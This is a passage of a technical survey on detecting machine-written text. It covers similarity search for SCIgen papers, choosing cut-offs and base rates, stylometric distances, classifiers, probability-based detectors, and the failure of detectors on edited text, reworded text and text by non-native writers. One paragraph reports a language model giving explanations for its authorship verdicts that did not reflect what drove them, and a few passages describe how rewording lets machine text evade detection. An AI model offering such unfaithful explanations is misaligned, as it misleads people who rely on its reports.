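- the ten most distinctive words of the query, meaning words that are frequent in it and rare elsewhere
- its ten main key phrases, which a program extracted
- its sequences of five words
- a simhash, which is a 64-bit fingerprint of the whole text, cut into five pieces

In the table, recall is the share of the 100 fakes that the search found, and precision is the share of the results that were fakes.

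| Feature | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| **Key phrases** | 0.007 | 0.997 |
| **Distinctive words** | 0.025 | 0.999 |
| **Simhash** | 0.105 | 0.060 |
| **Five-word sequences** | 1.000 | 0.467 |
| **Five-word sequences with feedback** | 0.960 | 0.987 |

Searching by key phrases or by distinctive words found nearly every fake, but key phrases also returned about 13,500 papers per query, almost a third of the collection, because genuine computer scientists use the same terms. Both methods still ranked the fakes at the top, so an editor reading down the list would have seen them first. The experiment had exactly 100 fakes, but outside an experiment an editor wouldn't know the number and so wouldn't know where to stop.

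Simhash is a standard tool for finding near-duplicates, so its failure shows that SCIgen papers are not near-duplicates of each other. Matching on five-word sequences returned only fakes but missed more than half of them, because two SCIgen papers often share no stock phrase of that length.

In the feedback step, the program submits each of the top ten results from the first search as a new query and combines the results. A fake that shares no phrase with the original query probably shares one with at least one of the ten. Recall more than doubled, while precision fell only to 0.96, or about four genuine papers per query. Feedback is risky if a genuine paper gets into the top ten, because the program then also searches for papers like it. This did not happen here, because the first search returned no genuine papers.

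Similarity search needs only one fake paper to start, so it suits a new generator whose code nobody has. Williams and Giles also describe an earlier method by other researchers, which searched the web for a paper's references, since SCIgen invents its citations. A forger can defeat that check by citing real papers. The check is still useful for confirming a verdict because it uses different evidence than word counts do.

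### Setting a cut-off on texts of known origin

A cut-off from another study rarely suits a new collection, because length, genre, lemmatisation and the number of references all change the distances. *Span-level Detection of AI-generated Scientific Text* (2025) makes the same point about current detectors, whose thresholds often fail when someone moves them from one journal or field to another. The analyst can set a new one in four steps:

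1. Divide the texts of known origin into references, calibration texts and test texts. All the texts by one author, and all the chunks of one paper, have to go in the same part.
2. Calculate the distance from each calibration text to its nearest machine-written reference.
3. Decide what share of human texts it is acceptable to flag, and choose the cut-off that flags that share of the human calibration texts.
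4. Apply the cut-off, unchanged, to the test texts and count the errors.

With 400 human calibration texts and a tolerated false positive rate of 1%, the analyst sorts the texts' distances and puts the cut-off just below the fifth smallest, so that four texts are flagged. The cut-off then depends on a handful of unusual texts, and it might easily flag two or seven in another 400 human texts. To show with 95% confidence that the false positive rate is no higher than 1%, the analyst needs about 300 human test texts with no false positives, or more texts if there are some.

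The cut-off in step 3 should depend on how bad it is to miss a machine text compared with flagging a human one. Many studies instead use the cut-off with the largest gap between the share of machine texts caught and the share of human texts flagged, which treats the two errors as equally bad. Suppose one cut-off catches 95% of machine texts and flags 10% of human ones, a gap of 85 points. A stricter one catches 80% and flags 0.5%, a gap of 79.5 points. The first has the larger gap, but a teacher who might accuse a student should use the second because it flags far fewer human texts.

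The analyst has to report both error rates, since either is easy to improve at the expense of the other. A detector that flags everything misses nothing. Labbé quotes an advertisement from Compilatio, a company that sells detection software, for "98,5% reliability" in finding AI-written passages, which the company explains as 19 passages found out of 20. Neither number tells a teacher how often the software flags passages by people. (Nineteen out of 20 is also 95%.)

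A single accuracy figure also omits this information. In a test set with 90 human texts and 10 machine texts, a program that always answers "human" is 90% accurate but detects none of the machine texts.

### How rare machine texts change the verdict

Even with both error rates, the analyst can't tell how likely a flagged text is to be machine-written without an estimate of how common such texts are. This is the base rate. Suppose a detector is right about 80% of machine texts and 80% of human texts, and a machine wrote 10% of the texts that an editor receives. Out of 1,000 texts:

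- 100 are machine-written, and the detector flags 80 of them.
- 900 are human, and the detector wrongly flags 180 of them.

The detector flags 260 texts, of which 80 (31%) are machine-written. More than two thirds of the flagged authors wrote their own texts, although the detector is right 80% of the time. A flag still raises the probability that a text is machine-written from 10% to 31%. Of the 740 texts that the detector did not flag, 20 (2.7%) are machine-written.

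The next table gives the share of flagged texts that are machine-written at three false-positive rates. In every case the detector catches 80% of machine-written texts.

| Machine texts among all texts | 20% of human texts flagged | 1% flagged | 0.1% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1%** | 4% | 45% | 89% |
| **10%** | 31% | 90% | 99% |
| **50%** | 80% | 99% | 99.9% |

Lowering the false-positive rate helps much more than catching more machine texts. In the 10% row, catching every machine text while still flagging 20% of human ones would raise the share only from 31% to 36%.

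The calculation is quicker with odds. The analyst multiplies the odds before the test by the ratio of the share of machine texts caught to the share of human texts flagged. With a base rate of 10%, the odds before the test are 1 to 9. The detector's ratio is 80/20, or 4, so the new odds are 4 to 9, a probability of 31% again.

The base rate also explains why publishers could rely on SciDetect. SCIgen papers are extremely rare among submissions, so a detector with a false-positive rate of even 1% would flag far more genuine papers than fake ones. Williams and Giles's search flagged about four genuine papers in 43,390, or roughly one in 11,000. This low rate kept precision at 0.96 even though only 0.2% of the collection was fake. With ten fakes instead of 100 and the same four false positives, precision would fall to about 0.71.

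If the 1-gram distance and Burrows's Delta both flag a text, multiplying their ratios would exaggerate the evidence, because both measure word frequencies and tend to be wrong about the same texts. An invented reference list is much closer to independent evidence.

### Screening in 2025 and 2026

Scientific publishers now use distance to known samples as one check among several. In 2020, Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist in Toulouse, and Labbé wrote a script that searches the published literature for computer-generated papers. In 2021 they adapted it to look for what they call tortured phrases. Cabanac, Labbé and Joelving give examples such as "bosom peril" for breast cancer and "kidney disappointment" for kidney failure. These phrases usually come from paraphrasing software that authors use to hide plagiarism. According to Proto, the script led to many more papers, including some that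 software had only partly written.

The script needs no distance or cut-off, and its false-positive rate is very low, because almost nobody writes "bosom peril" by accident. But it only finds the phrases on its list, so it can't detect fluent text from a language model.

arXiv has been testing prototype detectors that, according to the research institute Data & Society, check a text's density, its pattern of stop-words, its slide-like bullet lists and its traces of machine translation. They are meant to pick out submissions for a person to read closely, since many authors use a model only to polish their English. This is a sensible use of a detector with an uncertain error rate, because a false positive only leads to another reading.

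In a large-scale screening of its journals' 2024 submissions, the American Association for Cancer Research found that 23% of abstracts and 5% of peer reviews contained text that a language model had probably written, according to a Nature report relayed by Slashdot's *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews*. Fewer than a quarter of the authors had disclosed their use of AI, although the publisher requires it.

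Such figures are shares of flagged texts, so they include false positives and leave out missed texts. If both error rates are known, a simple formula corrects for them:

> share of machine texts = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (share of machine texts caught − false-positive rate)

In the earlier example, the detector flagged 26% of all texts, and the formula gives (0.26 − 0.20)/(0.80 − 0.20) = 10%, the correct share. For the cancer journals' abstracts, a detector that caught 90% of machine texts and flagged 1% of human ones would imply that about 25% were machine-written. If it flagged 10% of human ones, the share would be about 16%. The estimate for the peer reviews is more sensitive to false positives, because a detector that wrongly flagged 5% of human reviews would flag 5% of all reviews even if no reviewer had used a model.

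## Results on text written by large language models

The distances between SCIgen's papers are small because the program has few words and phrases. A language model has plenty of both, and may use a wider vocabulary within a single text than a person would, so text distances can only work on its output for some other reason. The usual suggestion is that a model's texts resemble one another more than texts by different people do, but experiments so far have tested only parts of this hypothesis.

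### Why a model's texts might be alike

If one model answers the same question 250 times, all the answers reflect a single set of writing habits, whereas answers from 250 people reflect 250 sets. Training on ratings probably also pushes the model's answers towards one style that raters favour.

The effect can be calculated for a single word. In the earlier worked example, the rate of "but" averaged 0.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points between texts. Suppose this standard deviation reflects real differences between writers, while a model's underlying rate is the same in every text. Chance adds variation to both groups, and more in short texts. The table gives the resulting standard deviations in percentage points.

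| Length of each text | Human texts | One model's texts |
|---|---|---|
| **300 words** | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| **1,000 words** | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| **10,000 words** | 0.12 | 0.07 |

The model's texts are clearly more uniform at 10,000 words, but the difference almost disappears at 300 words, so an analyst with short texts depends on many words that each contribute a little evidence.

Uniformity can also make the nearest-neighbour rule unreliable. Suppose a model has picked up the average habits of the people it learned from, so that its texts lie in the middle of the human ones. A person who often uses "but" is closer to that middle than to most other people, some of whom hardly use the word. If the average squared straight-line distance from the middle is 1 for human texts and 0.25 for the model's texts, then the average squared distance is 2 between two human texts, 0.5 between two machine texts,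 and 1.25 between a human text and a machine text. The nearest-neighbour rule would therefore attribute much human writing to the machine.

Setting a maximum distance from the machine samples avoids this, because 0.5 is well below 1.25. The nearest-neighbour rule is only safe if the model's average habits differ from people's by enough to outweigh the difference in spread.

### Short stories by a crowd and by three models

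O'Sullivan (2025), in *Stylometric comparisons of human versus AI-generated creative writing*, applied Burrows's Delta to stories that Nina Beguš had collected for another study. Beguš paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to write 250 stories of 150 to 500 words. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote 80 stories in total, and Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, wrote 50. Each story continued one of two openings, in which a human creates an artificial human and either the creator or someone else falls in love with it.

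O'Sullivan calculated Deltas from the 100 most frequent words and used them to draw a tree with average linkage and a two-dimensional map, on which the distances between texts match their Deltas as closely as possible. Each model's stories formed a tight group, and these groups joined into a larger machine group. GPT-4's stories were closer together than GPT-3.5's. The human stories were scattered, and a few GPT-3.5 stories landed among or next to them.

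O'Sullivan calls these overlaps rare but gives no error rate, which an editor would need to judge a single suspicious story. O'Sullivan identified the groups by looking at the tree and the map, with no cut-off and no held-out stories, so the experiment does not show how many of the 250 human stories Delta would have flagged.

The study's design also partly explains the contrast between tight and scattered groups, because the human stories came from many people and the machine stories from only three models. If one person had written 50 stories from the same two openings, those stories would probably have formed a tight group too. The result is good evidence that each model behaves like one author, but not that a model is more uniform than one author. This distinction matters to a teacher who compares an essay with the same student's earlier work.

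Length may also have contributed. If the models used more of the permitted 500 words than the crowd did, that alone would have made their stories group more tightly.

O'Sullivan thinks the method is sound for whole collections but warns against using it to accuse students. Students' writing changes from task to task, some of them write in a second or third language, and many get help from tutors and grammar checkers.

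### Testing the uniformity

Separating uniformity from the number of authors requires many texts by one person and equally many by one model. *Decoding AI Authorship* (Alsadhan, 2026) has such texts, although it studies imitation. It uses 300 poems each by Walt Whitman and William Wordsworth and 3,000 tweets each by Donald Trump and Barack Obama. Three models wrote the same number of texts in each person's style. The table gives the number of types in each set divided by the number of tokens. The sets being compared are similar in length, which matters because this ratio falls as a collection grows.

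| | The person | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Whitman, poems** | 0.115 | 0.102 | 0.082 | 0.054 |
| **Wordsworth, poems** | 0.110 | 0.090 | 0.078 | 0.052 |
| **Trump, tweets** | 0.090 | 0.025 | 0.011 | 0.028 |
| **Obama, tweets** | 0.092 | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.016 |

Whitman's 300 poems contain about 7,400 types and Claude's 300 imitations about 3,300. Trump's tweets contain about 5,000 types and Gemini's only about 600. The gap for the tweets is probably exaggerated, because the models tweeted only about economics and healthcare, and the requests were worded almost identically. The poems are a fairer test, since Alsadhan took the topics of the generated poems from the human ones. All three models reused their vocabulary more in the poems than a single person did, though GPT-4o only slightly more. The models share this weakness with SCIgen, to a lesser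 degree, and it shows only when several texts are considered together.

Zeng, Tang and colleagues (2025) measured uniformity directly in *Human Texts Are Outliers*. They used a neural network called RoBERTa, rather than word counts, to turn each text into a list of numbers, then computed 1 minus the cosine between the lists, as in cosine Delta. One set of texts was unaltered and came from the DeepFake benchmark. The other came from RAID, which includes texts altered to evade detectors.

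| Average distance between | Unaltered texts | Texts altered to evade detection |
|---|---|---|
| **Two machine texts** | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| **Two human texts** | 0.47 | 0.87 |
| **One of each** | 1.60 | 0.79 |

In both sets, machine texts are closer to one another than human texts are. The problem with nearest neighbours occurs in practice in the altered set, where a human text is on average closer to a machine text (0.79) than to another human text (0.87). A maximum distance from the machine texts would still separate the two groups on average, since machine texts are on average only 0.19 from one another.

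These distances are weaker evidence about word frequencies because Zeng and colleagues had trained the network contrastively, which teaches it to pull some texts together and push others apart. The average distance of 1.60, out of a possible 2, suggests that the network had learned to push human and machine texts apart in particular.

The detector that Zeng and colleagues built on this idea resembles Labbé's cut-off for SCIgen. During training, the network finds the centre of the machine texts and moves them closer to it. The detector then labels a text as human if it is too far from that centre, so human texts don't need to resemble one another. On the DeepFake benchmark, it wrongly flagged 8.9% of human texts when set to catch 95% of machine texts.

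### Essays of a few hundred words

Zhu and Lei (2025) tested Delta on argumentative essays and reported accuracy above 80% at lengths from about 100 to 550 words. Accuracy varied with essay length and the number of frequent words used in the analysis.

That is better than the section on unequal lengths would suggest. The expected count of "but" in a 100-word essay is 0.5, so its measured rate is usually 0% or 1%. With the mean and standard deviation of the worked example, these rates give z-scores of −5 and +5. Even the rate of "the", which averages 5.5%, varies by chance by about 2.3 percentage points in 100 words, while it normally varies by 0.5 points between texts. Eder needed thousands of words to pick out one novelist, but those tests offered a hundred novels to choose from. Telling two groups apart is much easier, especially if the model's average rates are far from the students'.

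Accuracy of 80% is still low for a verdict on one essay, as the base-rate calculation showed.

### Classifiers trained on style

Delta gives each word on its list the same weight, whether or not the word helps distinguish human from machine writing. A trained classifier learns the weights from labelled examples. It can also combine word counts with other features, such as sentence structure and punctuation.

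In *Stylometry recognizes human and LLM-generated texts in short samples*, Przystalski, Argasiński and colleagues (2025) trained such classifiers on texts ten sentences long. The human texts were Wikipedia summaries, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several open models wrote about the same terms. The classifiers were decision trees and LightGBM, which works much like XGBoost. For pairs of sources, accuracy ranged from 0.79 to 1.00, and was 0.98 for Wikipedia against GPT-4 on a balanced set. With seven sources to choose from, the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and about 0 for guessing, reached 0.87.

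Ten sentences are perhaps 200 words, so these results are far better than Delta's on essays of that length. But the tasks differ, and some of the 0.98 may come from recognising Wikipedia's house style. The features that mattered most to the classifiers included marks of encyclopaedic writing as well as the models' overused words and more standardised grammar. Przystalski and colleagues limit their claim to a well-defined type of text.

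Lu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Synergizing Stylometrics with Semantics*, also report their best-known result on Wikipedia text. Their network, which combines stylistic features with a representation of meaning, scored 95.6% on macro-F1, the F1 score averaged over all classes. They attribute this to "style inertia", a language model's tendency to keep its style whatever it writes about, which is the same idea as the uniformity hypothesis.

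How well such features work depends heavily on the generator. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* trained a logistic regression classifier on 14 features of texts from Wikipedia, WikiHow, Reddit (answers and stories) and research abstracts. The classifier was right 91.7% of the time for eight open models together, compared with 50% for guessing. The table shows its accuracy for one generator at a time.

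| Generator | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| **Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters** | 99.1% |
| **Qwen 2.5, 72 billion** | 92.5% |
| **GPT-OSS, 20 billion** | 98.8% |
| **GPT-OSS, 120 billion** | 79.5% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 82.1% |
| **GPT-5.4-mini** | 78.6% |

Within the Qwen and GPT-OSS families, the larger model was harder to detect. The two commercial models that were hardest to detect are also the newest in the study, and the classifier was wrong about roughly one text in five. In the main collection, lexical diversity was about two standard deviations higher in machine texts than in human ones.

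None of these 14 features is a distance, so the figures don't carry over directly to Delta. But they are a reason to distrust results from the years of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If features this simple work much less well on the commercial models of 2026 than on small open models, word frequencies may work somewhat less well too.

### Detectors that use a model's own probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to every word, so a detector can ask how probable a questioned text is. DetectGPT does this by comparing the text with slightly changed versions of itself, as *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025) explains. A second program produces the changed versions by rewording a few phrases. The score is:

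> D(x) = log p(x) − average of log p(x′)

Here x is the text, x′ stands for its reworded versions, and p is the probability under the suspected model. If the text has a log-probability of −200 and its reworded versions average −230, the score is the difference, 30. This suggests that the model wrote the text, because a model tends to produce wordings that are more probable under it than the alternatives. A person's text might have a log-probability of −260, with its reworded versions averaging −265. The score is then only 5, because the person's wording was not chosen to be probable under the model, so rewording makes little difference.

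Binoculars, a later detector, uses two related models and does not reword the text. It measures how improbable the text is under one model, then divides this by how improbable the other model's predictions are under the same model. An unusual topic raises both numbers, so the ratio depends less on the topic than a plain probability does.

*Beyond Easy Wins* (2025) tested several such detectors on machine-paraphrased text from small models. The results are areas under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random machine text gets a more machine-like score than a random human text. Random guessing gives 50%.

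| Detector | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | Llama 3.2, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| **Binoculars** | 85.8% | 93.6% |
| **Fast-DetectGPT** | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| **Plain log-likelihood** | 75.9% | 78.5% |

Comparing probabilities with a reference point clearly works better than using the probabilities alone. However, the results of both of the better detectors still varied by seven or eight points between two models of the same family.

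Text written to an instruction is harder to detect. Wang and colleagues found that detectors that use two models also perform much worse on it, because the two models differ less in how they predict such text. Their alternative measures how a single model's uncertainty changes from word to word, since it rises and falls more sharply in machine text than in human text.

### Four methods on one test set

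Studies of distances, classifiers and probabilities usually use different texts, so their scores are hard to compare. The PAN workshop, which runs yearly authorship competitions, provides one of the few direct comparisons. Its 2025 task mixed essays, fiction and news, and the machine texts came from models including GPT, Gemini, Llama and DeepSeek. *Generative AI Detection Using Simple Feature Selection and SVM* (Larson, 2025) lists the results of one entry and three comparison methods on the final test.

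- The TF-IDF classifier uses word frequencies and gives less weight to words found in most texts.
- Larson's classifier uses only the 40 most frequent words and word pairs and the 15 most frequent punctuation patterns.
- Binoculars here runs on Llama 3.1.
- PPMd CBC is a text distance based on compression, a relative of the normalised compression distance with a different compression program and formula.

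The last column assumes that a machine wrote one text in ten.

| Method | Human texts flagged | Machine texts missed | Flagged texts that are machine-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| **TF-IDF classifier** | 20.1% | 15.3% | 32% |
| **Larson's classifier** | 33.0% | 17.8% | 22% |
| **Binoculars** | 31.4% | 20.6% | 22% |
| **PPMd CBC** | 78.4% | 12.9% | 11% |

The compression distance is almost useless here because it flags nearly every text as machine-written. It therefore misses the fewest machine texts, but a flag raises the probability of machine writing only from 10% to 11%. It still scored 0.735 for correct answers, probably because most of the test texts were machine-written, as in the validation set (71%).

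The classifier based on word frequencies did best, ahead of the detector that uses a language model's probabilities. This is encouraging for word-based methods in general, but the classifier was trained on 23,707 labelled texts, and the comparison includes no version of Delta. We also can't infer much about Delta from a compression distance, which depends on repeated strings of characters and not on the rates of common words.

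All four error rates would be unacceptable in a school. Larson's average score fell from 0.949 on the validation texts to 0.814 on the final test, which used texts Larson had not seen. A different mix of genres may have contributed to the drop, because Larson's word list includes "said", "her" and "him", which are much more common in fiction than in essays.

### The models of 2026

The experiments by O'Sullivan and by Przystalski and colleagues, like the Russian diary study, used models that are now several generations old. No published study appears to give error rates for a text distance on text from the leading models of 2026.

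The closest result comes from *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, which compared 34 models released up to October 2026 using Burrows's Delta with the 150 most common words and 16 features of punctuation, sentences and layout. Each model wrote up to 25 stories, 25 news articles and 25 opinion pieces, and the paper calculated the distance between two models from their average z-scores on the same prompts. These distances did not include the human articles, so the analysis doesn't measure false positives.

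Text distances also show how similarly different models write. Two random halves of one model's texts were about 0.2 apart, which is the smallest distance one can expect between two models. Most of the newest releases from the Chinese companies Moonshot, Zhipu, Alibaba and MiniMax were almost that close to the nearest Claude or GPT model, at 0.21 to 0.24, while earlier releases from the same companies were at least 0.27 away. One likely reason the newer models are closer is distillation, in which a company trains its model on another model's output.

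A reference collection with recent Claude and GPT texts will probably also cover some models whose texts it does not include. But the distances are averages over dozens of texts, and a single essay would be much further from any of these models by chance.

The best current detectors leave little room for improvement on text written entirely by a person or entirely by a machine. The same study gave leading language models one text at a time, without examples, and asked who had written it. It also ran Pangram 4.1, a commercial classifier. These are the results on a sample of fully human and fully machine-written documents.

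| Detector | Human texts recognised | Machine texts recognised |
|---|---|---|
| **Pangram 4.1** | 100.0% | 96.5% |
| **Claude Fable 5.2** | 100.0% | 96.5% |
| **GPT-6.1 Sol** | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| **Gemini 4 Carbon** | 99.6% | 96.5% |
| **Kimi K3.1 Pro** | 98.7% | 95.1% |
| **DeepSeek V4.1 Flash** | 85.6% | 89.5% |

On a larger set of 9,687 human documents, Pangram flagged none and Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one. By the 3/n rule, Pangram's false-positive rate on such documents is at most about one in 3,200. This success is recent, as GPT-4o, from 2024, judged only 55% of texts correctly in the same kind of test, although that test also included texts of mixed origin. The choice of model still matters, since DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrongly flagged about one human text in seven.

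The evidence does not show that text distances are more accurate than detectors like these. The best accuracy for a distance in this area is Pawłowski and Walkowiak's 96.9% on French fiction, from a collection that was mostly machine-written.

Text distances are quick to compute. O'Sullivan's 380 stories make 72,010 pairs, and comparing 100 words per pair takes a laptop a few seconds at most. By comparison, GPT-6.1 Sol costs about $27 per 1,000 documents and Pangram about $376. An editor can also compute a distance without sending a confidential manuscript to another company. There is no model to train, but the analyst still needs labelled texts as references and for setting the cut-off, which reduces the saving.

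Anyone can also check what produced a distance by breaking it down word by word, as Pronin and Kazartsev did. Language models can explain their verdicts too, and often quote the passages they rely on, but the reason they give may not be the one that determined the verdict. In nearly a tenth of its explanations for fully human texts, Claude Opus 5.5 cited a date as a sign that the text was older than language models. Yet when the researchers changed every year in 190 dated documents to 2026, at most four of its verdicts on the prose changed. Just as many changed when they ran the same prompt twice on the original texts, whereas a distance is the same every time it is calculated.

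## Texts and writers that defeat the method

The best detectors are nearly perfect on documents that one person or one model wrote alone. Editors and teachers often face harder cases, such as a text that a person and a model wrote together, or one by a person whose writing is unlike anything in the reference collection. Text distances fail on these texts for different reasons, and some of the failures can be fixed.

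### Documents written partly by a machine

If an author replaces a 250-word paragraph of a genuine 5,000-word paper with SCIgen text, the paper's 1-gram distance from any other text changes by at most 0.05, because only 5% of the tokens have changed. Its average distance from SCIgen papers would fall only from 0.62 to about 0.61, still well above the Labbés' limit of 0.55.

Burrows's Delta is no more sensitive. The generator in the earlier example uses "but" for 0.2% of its words, where people average 0.5%. One paragraph from it lowers the paper's rate from 0.5% to 0.485%, a drop of 0.15 standard deviations. Cutting the paper into chunks would isolate the paragraph, but its 250 words are too few for a reliable distance.

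Nguyen and Labbé therefore compare single sentences by their grammar. A program called a parser turns each sentence into a tree, which divides it into phrases and the phrases into nouns, verbs and so on. The researchers delete the words and keep only the grammatical labels, because SCIgen's rules fix the structure of a sentence and vary the vocabulary. They then look for the largest piece that two trees have in common:

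> GSS(A, B) = 2 × N(AB) / (N(A) + N(B))

GSS stands for grammatical structure similarity. N(A) and N(B) are the numbers of labels in the two trees, and N(AB) is the number in the piece they share. SCIgen's phrases "a novel framework for the development of scatter/gather I/O" and "a novel system for the analysis of gigabit switches" share five of nine words, so their 1-gram distance is 0.44. Their trees have 19 labels each and share 17, so their similarity is 2 × 17/(19 + 19), or 0.89.

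Sentence structure alone is a poor test, because people also write "the rest of the paper is organized as follows". With a cut-off of 0.5, it flagged 95% of genuine sentences as generated. Nguyen and Labbé also compared words, matching a sentence with a generated one only if more than 30% of the distinct words in the two appeared in both. They then averaged each sentence's score with those of the sentences before and after it.

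| Generated papers used as samples | Genuine sentences flagged | Generated sentences missed |
|---|---|---|
| **80** | 0.8% | 25% |
| **160** | 0.8% | 19% |
| **320** | 1% | 17% |
| **40, from SCIgen only** | 0.2% | 21% |

The samples in the first three rows came in equal numbers from SCIgen, its physics version, Mathgen and the grant-proposal generator. The last row shows a test on the physics version, which uses SCIgen's sentence structures with different technical terms. The method caught 79% of those sentences with no physics papers among its samples. Ordinary classifiers trained on word counts did much worse. With 160 samples, a random forest flagged 5% of genuine sentences and missed 58% of generated ones.

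Genuine papers in the test averaged 192 sentences, so a false-positive rate of 0.8% means one or two false flags per paper. An editor should ignore isolated flags and look for several close together. Averaging a sentence's score with those of its neighbours can also hide generated text. A generated sentence that scores 0.9 between two genuine ones that score 0 ends up at 0.3 and passes. Nguyen and Labbé tested on papers that were generated throughout, where nearly every sentence had generated neighbours, so the method would probably miss more than 19% of the generated sentences in a paper with only a few inserted.

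The method needs samples from the generator or a closely related one. Nguyen and Labbé call it impractical for new generators with no available samples, for Markov chains and for neural networks, which have no fixed set of sentence structures.

The best evidence that a short machine-written insertion can be detected comes from Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*. They had a small language model, GPT-2, extend newspaper articles, sometimes by a single sentence. Grover, a neural network trained to recognise machine-written news, caught only 1% of the articles with one generated sentence. After further training on such articles, it was right 95% of the time. The generated sentence always came at the end, though, which may have made it easier to find.

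According to *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), a review of the field, detectors do poorly on single sentences in text that a person and a model wrote together when the model's passages are short, when the two take turns often, or when the person has edited the model's sentences.

### Edited, reworded and imitated text

Many people write a draft and ask a model to improve it. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* covers both this case and fully generated text. Three open models edited 1,000 human texts in response to 31 kinds of request, from correcting grammar to restructuring, producing 273,420 edited versions. The table gives areas under the curve, here on a scale from 0 to 1. EditLens is a neural network trained to estimate how much a model has edited a text.

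| Detector | Human or generated? | Human or edited? | Edited or generated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **14 style features** | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| **EditLens** | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| **Both, averaged** | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

The style features separate edited text almost perfectly from generated text, but not from human text. Generation raises both word variety and entropy, while editing raises variety slightly and lowers entropy, so a reference collection of fully generated texts is a poor guide to edited ones.

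Editing has one strong and consistent effect, a lower share of content words such as nouns and verbs. The average drop is about three times its standard deviation across texts, but this figure compares each text with its own draft. An analyst without the draft has to spot the drop among the ordinary differences between writers, which probably explains why the features reach only 0.80.

Detection is much easier for someone who has the writer's draft. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used 86 student essays from 2021, each with an expert's comments and the student's own revision. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic received the same drafts and comments, and their revisions were compared with the students' using a learned representation of meaning. The students made small changes in different directions, while the models made large changes that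 all went in the same direction, even when asked for minimal changes. The models' versions ended up in a region that contained no human essays. A teacher who collects drafts could look for this pattern across a class, although a word distance may not show it as clearly as a representation of meaning does.

Rewording machine text weakens detection further. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes tests of seven detectors on college admission essays by ChatGPT. After ChatGPT reworded its own essays, detection rates fell from as much as 100% to at most 13%. For scientific abstracts, the highest rate fell from 68% to 28%. Those detectors date from 2023, and EditLens shows that later ones can learn to recognise a model's revisions. A word distance has no such training, and rewording changes the counts it depends on, which moves the text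 away from the machine samples.

Asking a model to copy a particular writer has a smaller effect. In the study of Whitman, Wordsworth, Trump and Obama, Alsadhan trained one classifier on word counts and another on eight features, including perplexity and emotional tone. The classifiers' accuracy varied with the model and the writer it copied.

| Imitation | Word counts | Eight features |
|---|---|---|
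| **GPT-4o as Obama** | 80.5% | 84.2% |
| **GPT-4o as Wordsworth** | 81.5% | 88.6% |
| **Gemini 1.5 Pro as Whitman** | 84.1% | 94.2% |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet as Trump** | 93.9% | 96.2% |

The word counts were less accurate in all twelve combinations of model and writer. Alsadhan did not test the models writing in their own style, so the figures do not show how much the imitation reduced accuracy. The classifiers were also trained on hundreds or thousands of genuine texts by each writer, which a teacher rarely has. The models were told only whom to imitate, and a model fine-tuned on the writer's texts is harder to catch, as the Russian diaries showed.

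The analyst can reduce these failures by adding edited and imitated samples to the reference collection as separate groups. They can then at least label a text "edited", which many publishers and teachers treat differently from "generated".

### True and false text from the same model

Even a perfect detector identifies only who or what wrote a text. Schuster and colleagues tested whether style can also distinguish false text from true text when a model writes both.

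In one experiment, Grover's text generator extended CNN news articles by answering questions about them. Annotators labeled the answers true or false, and the researchers trained the detector to tell articles with true answers from those with false ones. The detector was right 71% of the time, compared with 51% for always choosing the more common kind. Part of its accuracy came from false answers tending to be longer. On answers of up to ten words, it was right 62% of the time.

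In the other experiment, the researchers reversed the meaning of a few statements in *New York Times* articles by removing some negations and adding equally many elsewhere. The detector was right 53% of the time when two statements had been changed and 65% when ten had. A word distance would do no better, because the number of negations stays the same and the 1-gram distance between the original article and the false one is therefore 0 or very close to it. With two changes in a 1,000-word article, even the 2-gram distance is only about 0.003.

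The same detector was right 83% to 95% of the time when it had to tell machine text from human text. Telling true machine text from false is harder because a language model writes the same way whether its user wants a true sentence or a false one. A careful journalist and a propagandist who use the same model therefore produce text in the same style. Word counts have had some success in detecting human deception because people tend to change how they speak and write when they lie.

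SCIgen can only write nonsense, so proof that it wrote a paper is also proof that the paper is worthless. The same is not true of a language model, which can write up a real experiment accurately. A person can also invent data without any help, so an editor who wants to know whether the results are true has to check the facts, the data and the references. In the experiment with CNN articles, a volunteer who judged the answers from the text alone had an F1 score of 0.68, and one who could look things up reached 0.84.

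### Writers unlike the reference texts

A text is far from the human references whenever its writer differs from the people who wrote them, for whatever reason. People writing in a second language often use fewer different words, simpler sentences and more repetition, so their texts look unusual next to references by native speakers.

Which human writers a detector mistakes for machines depends on what it measures. Detectors that measure how predictable a text is tend to flag second-language writers, whose word choices are easier to predict. In the study of AI writers and editors, varied vocabulary was the most dependable sign of recent models. A detector that relies on it would probably flag fluent writers with a large vocabulary instead.

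In the best-known study, from 2023, researchers ran seven detectors on essays that Chinese students had written for TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged more than half of the essays, and nearly 98% were flagged by at least one detector. The same detectors made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders, but the two groups of essays differed in topic and purpose as well as in the writers' first language.

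Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, avoided that problem by comparing each of 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native writers with a version corrected by native-speaking editors at a commercial service. The table gives the share of manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, before ChatGPT could have influenced them, that some of the 13 detectors flagged.

| Detector | Original | After human editing |
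|---|---|---|
| **Binoculars** | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| **BiScope** | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| **MAGE** | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| **Fast-DetectGPT** | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| **RADAR** | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| **RoBERTa classifier** | 93.1% | 93.9% |
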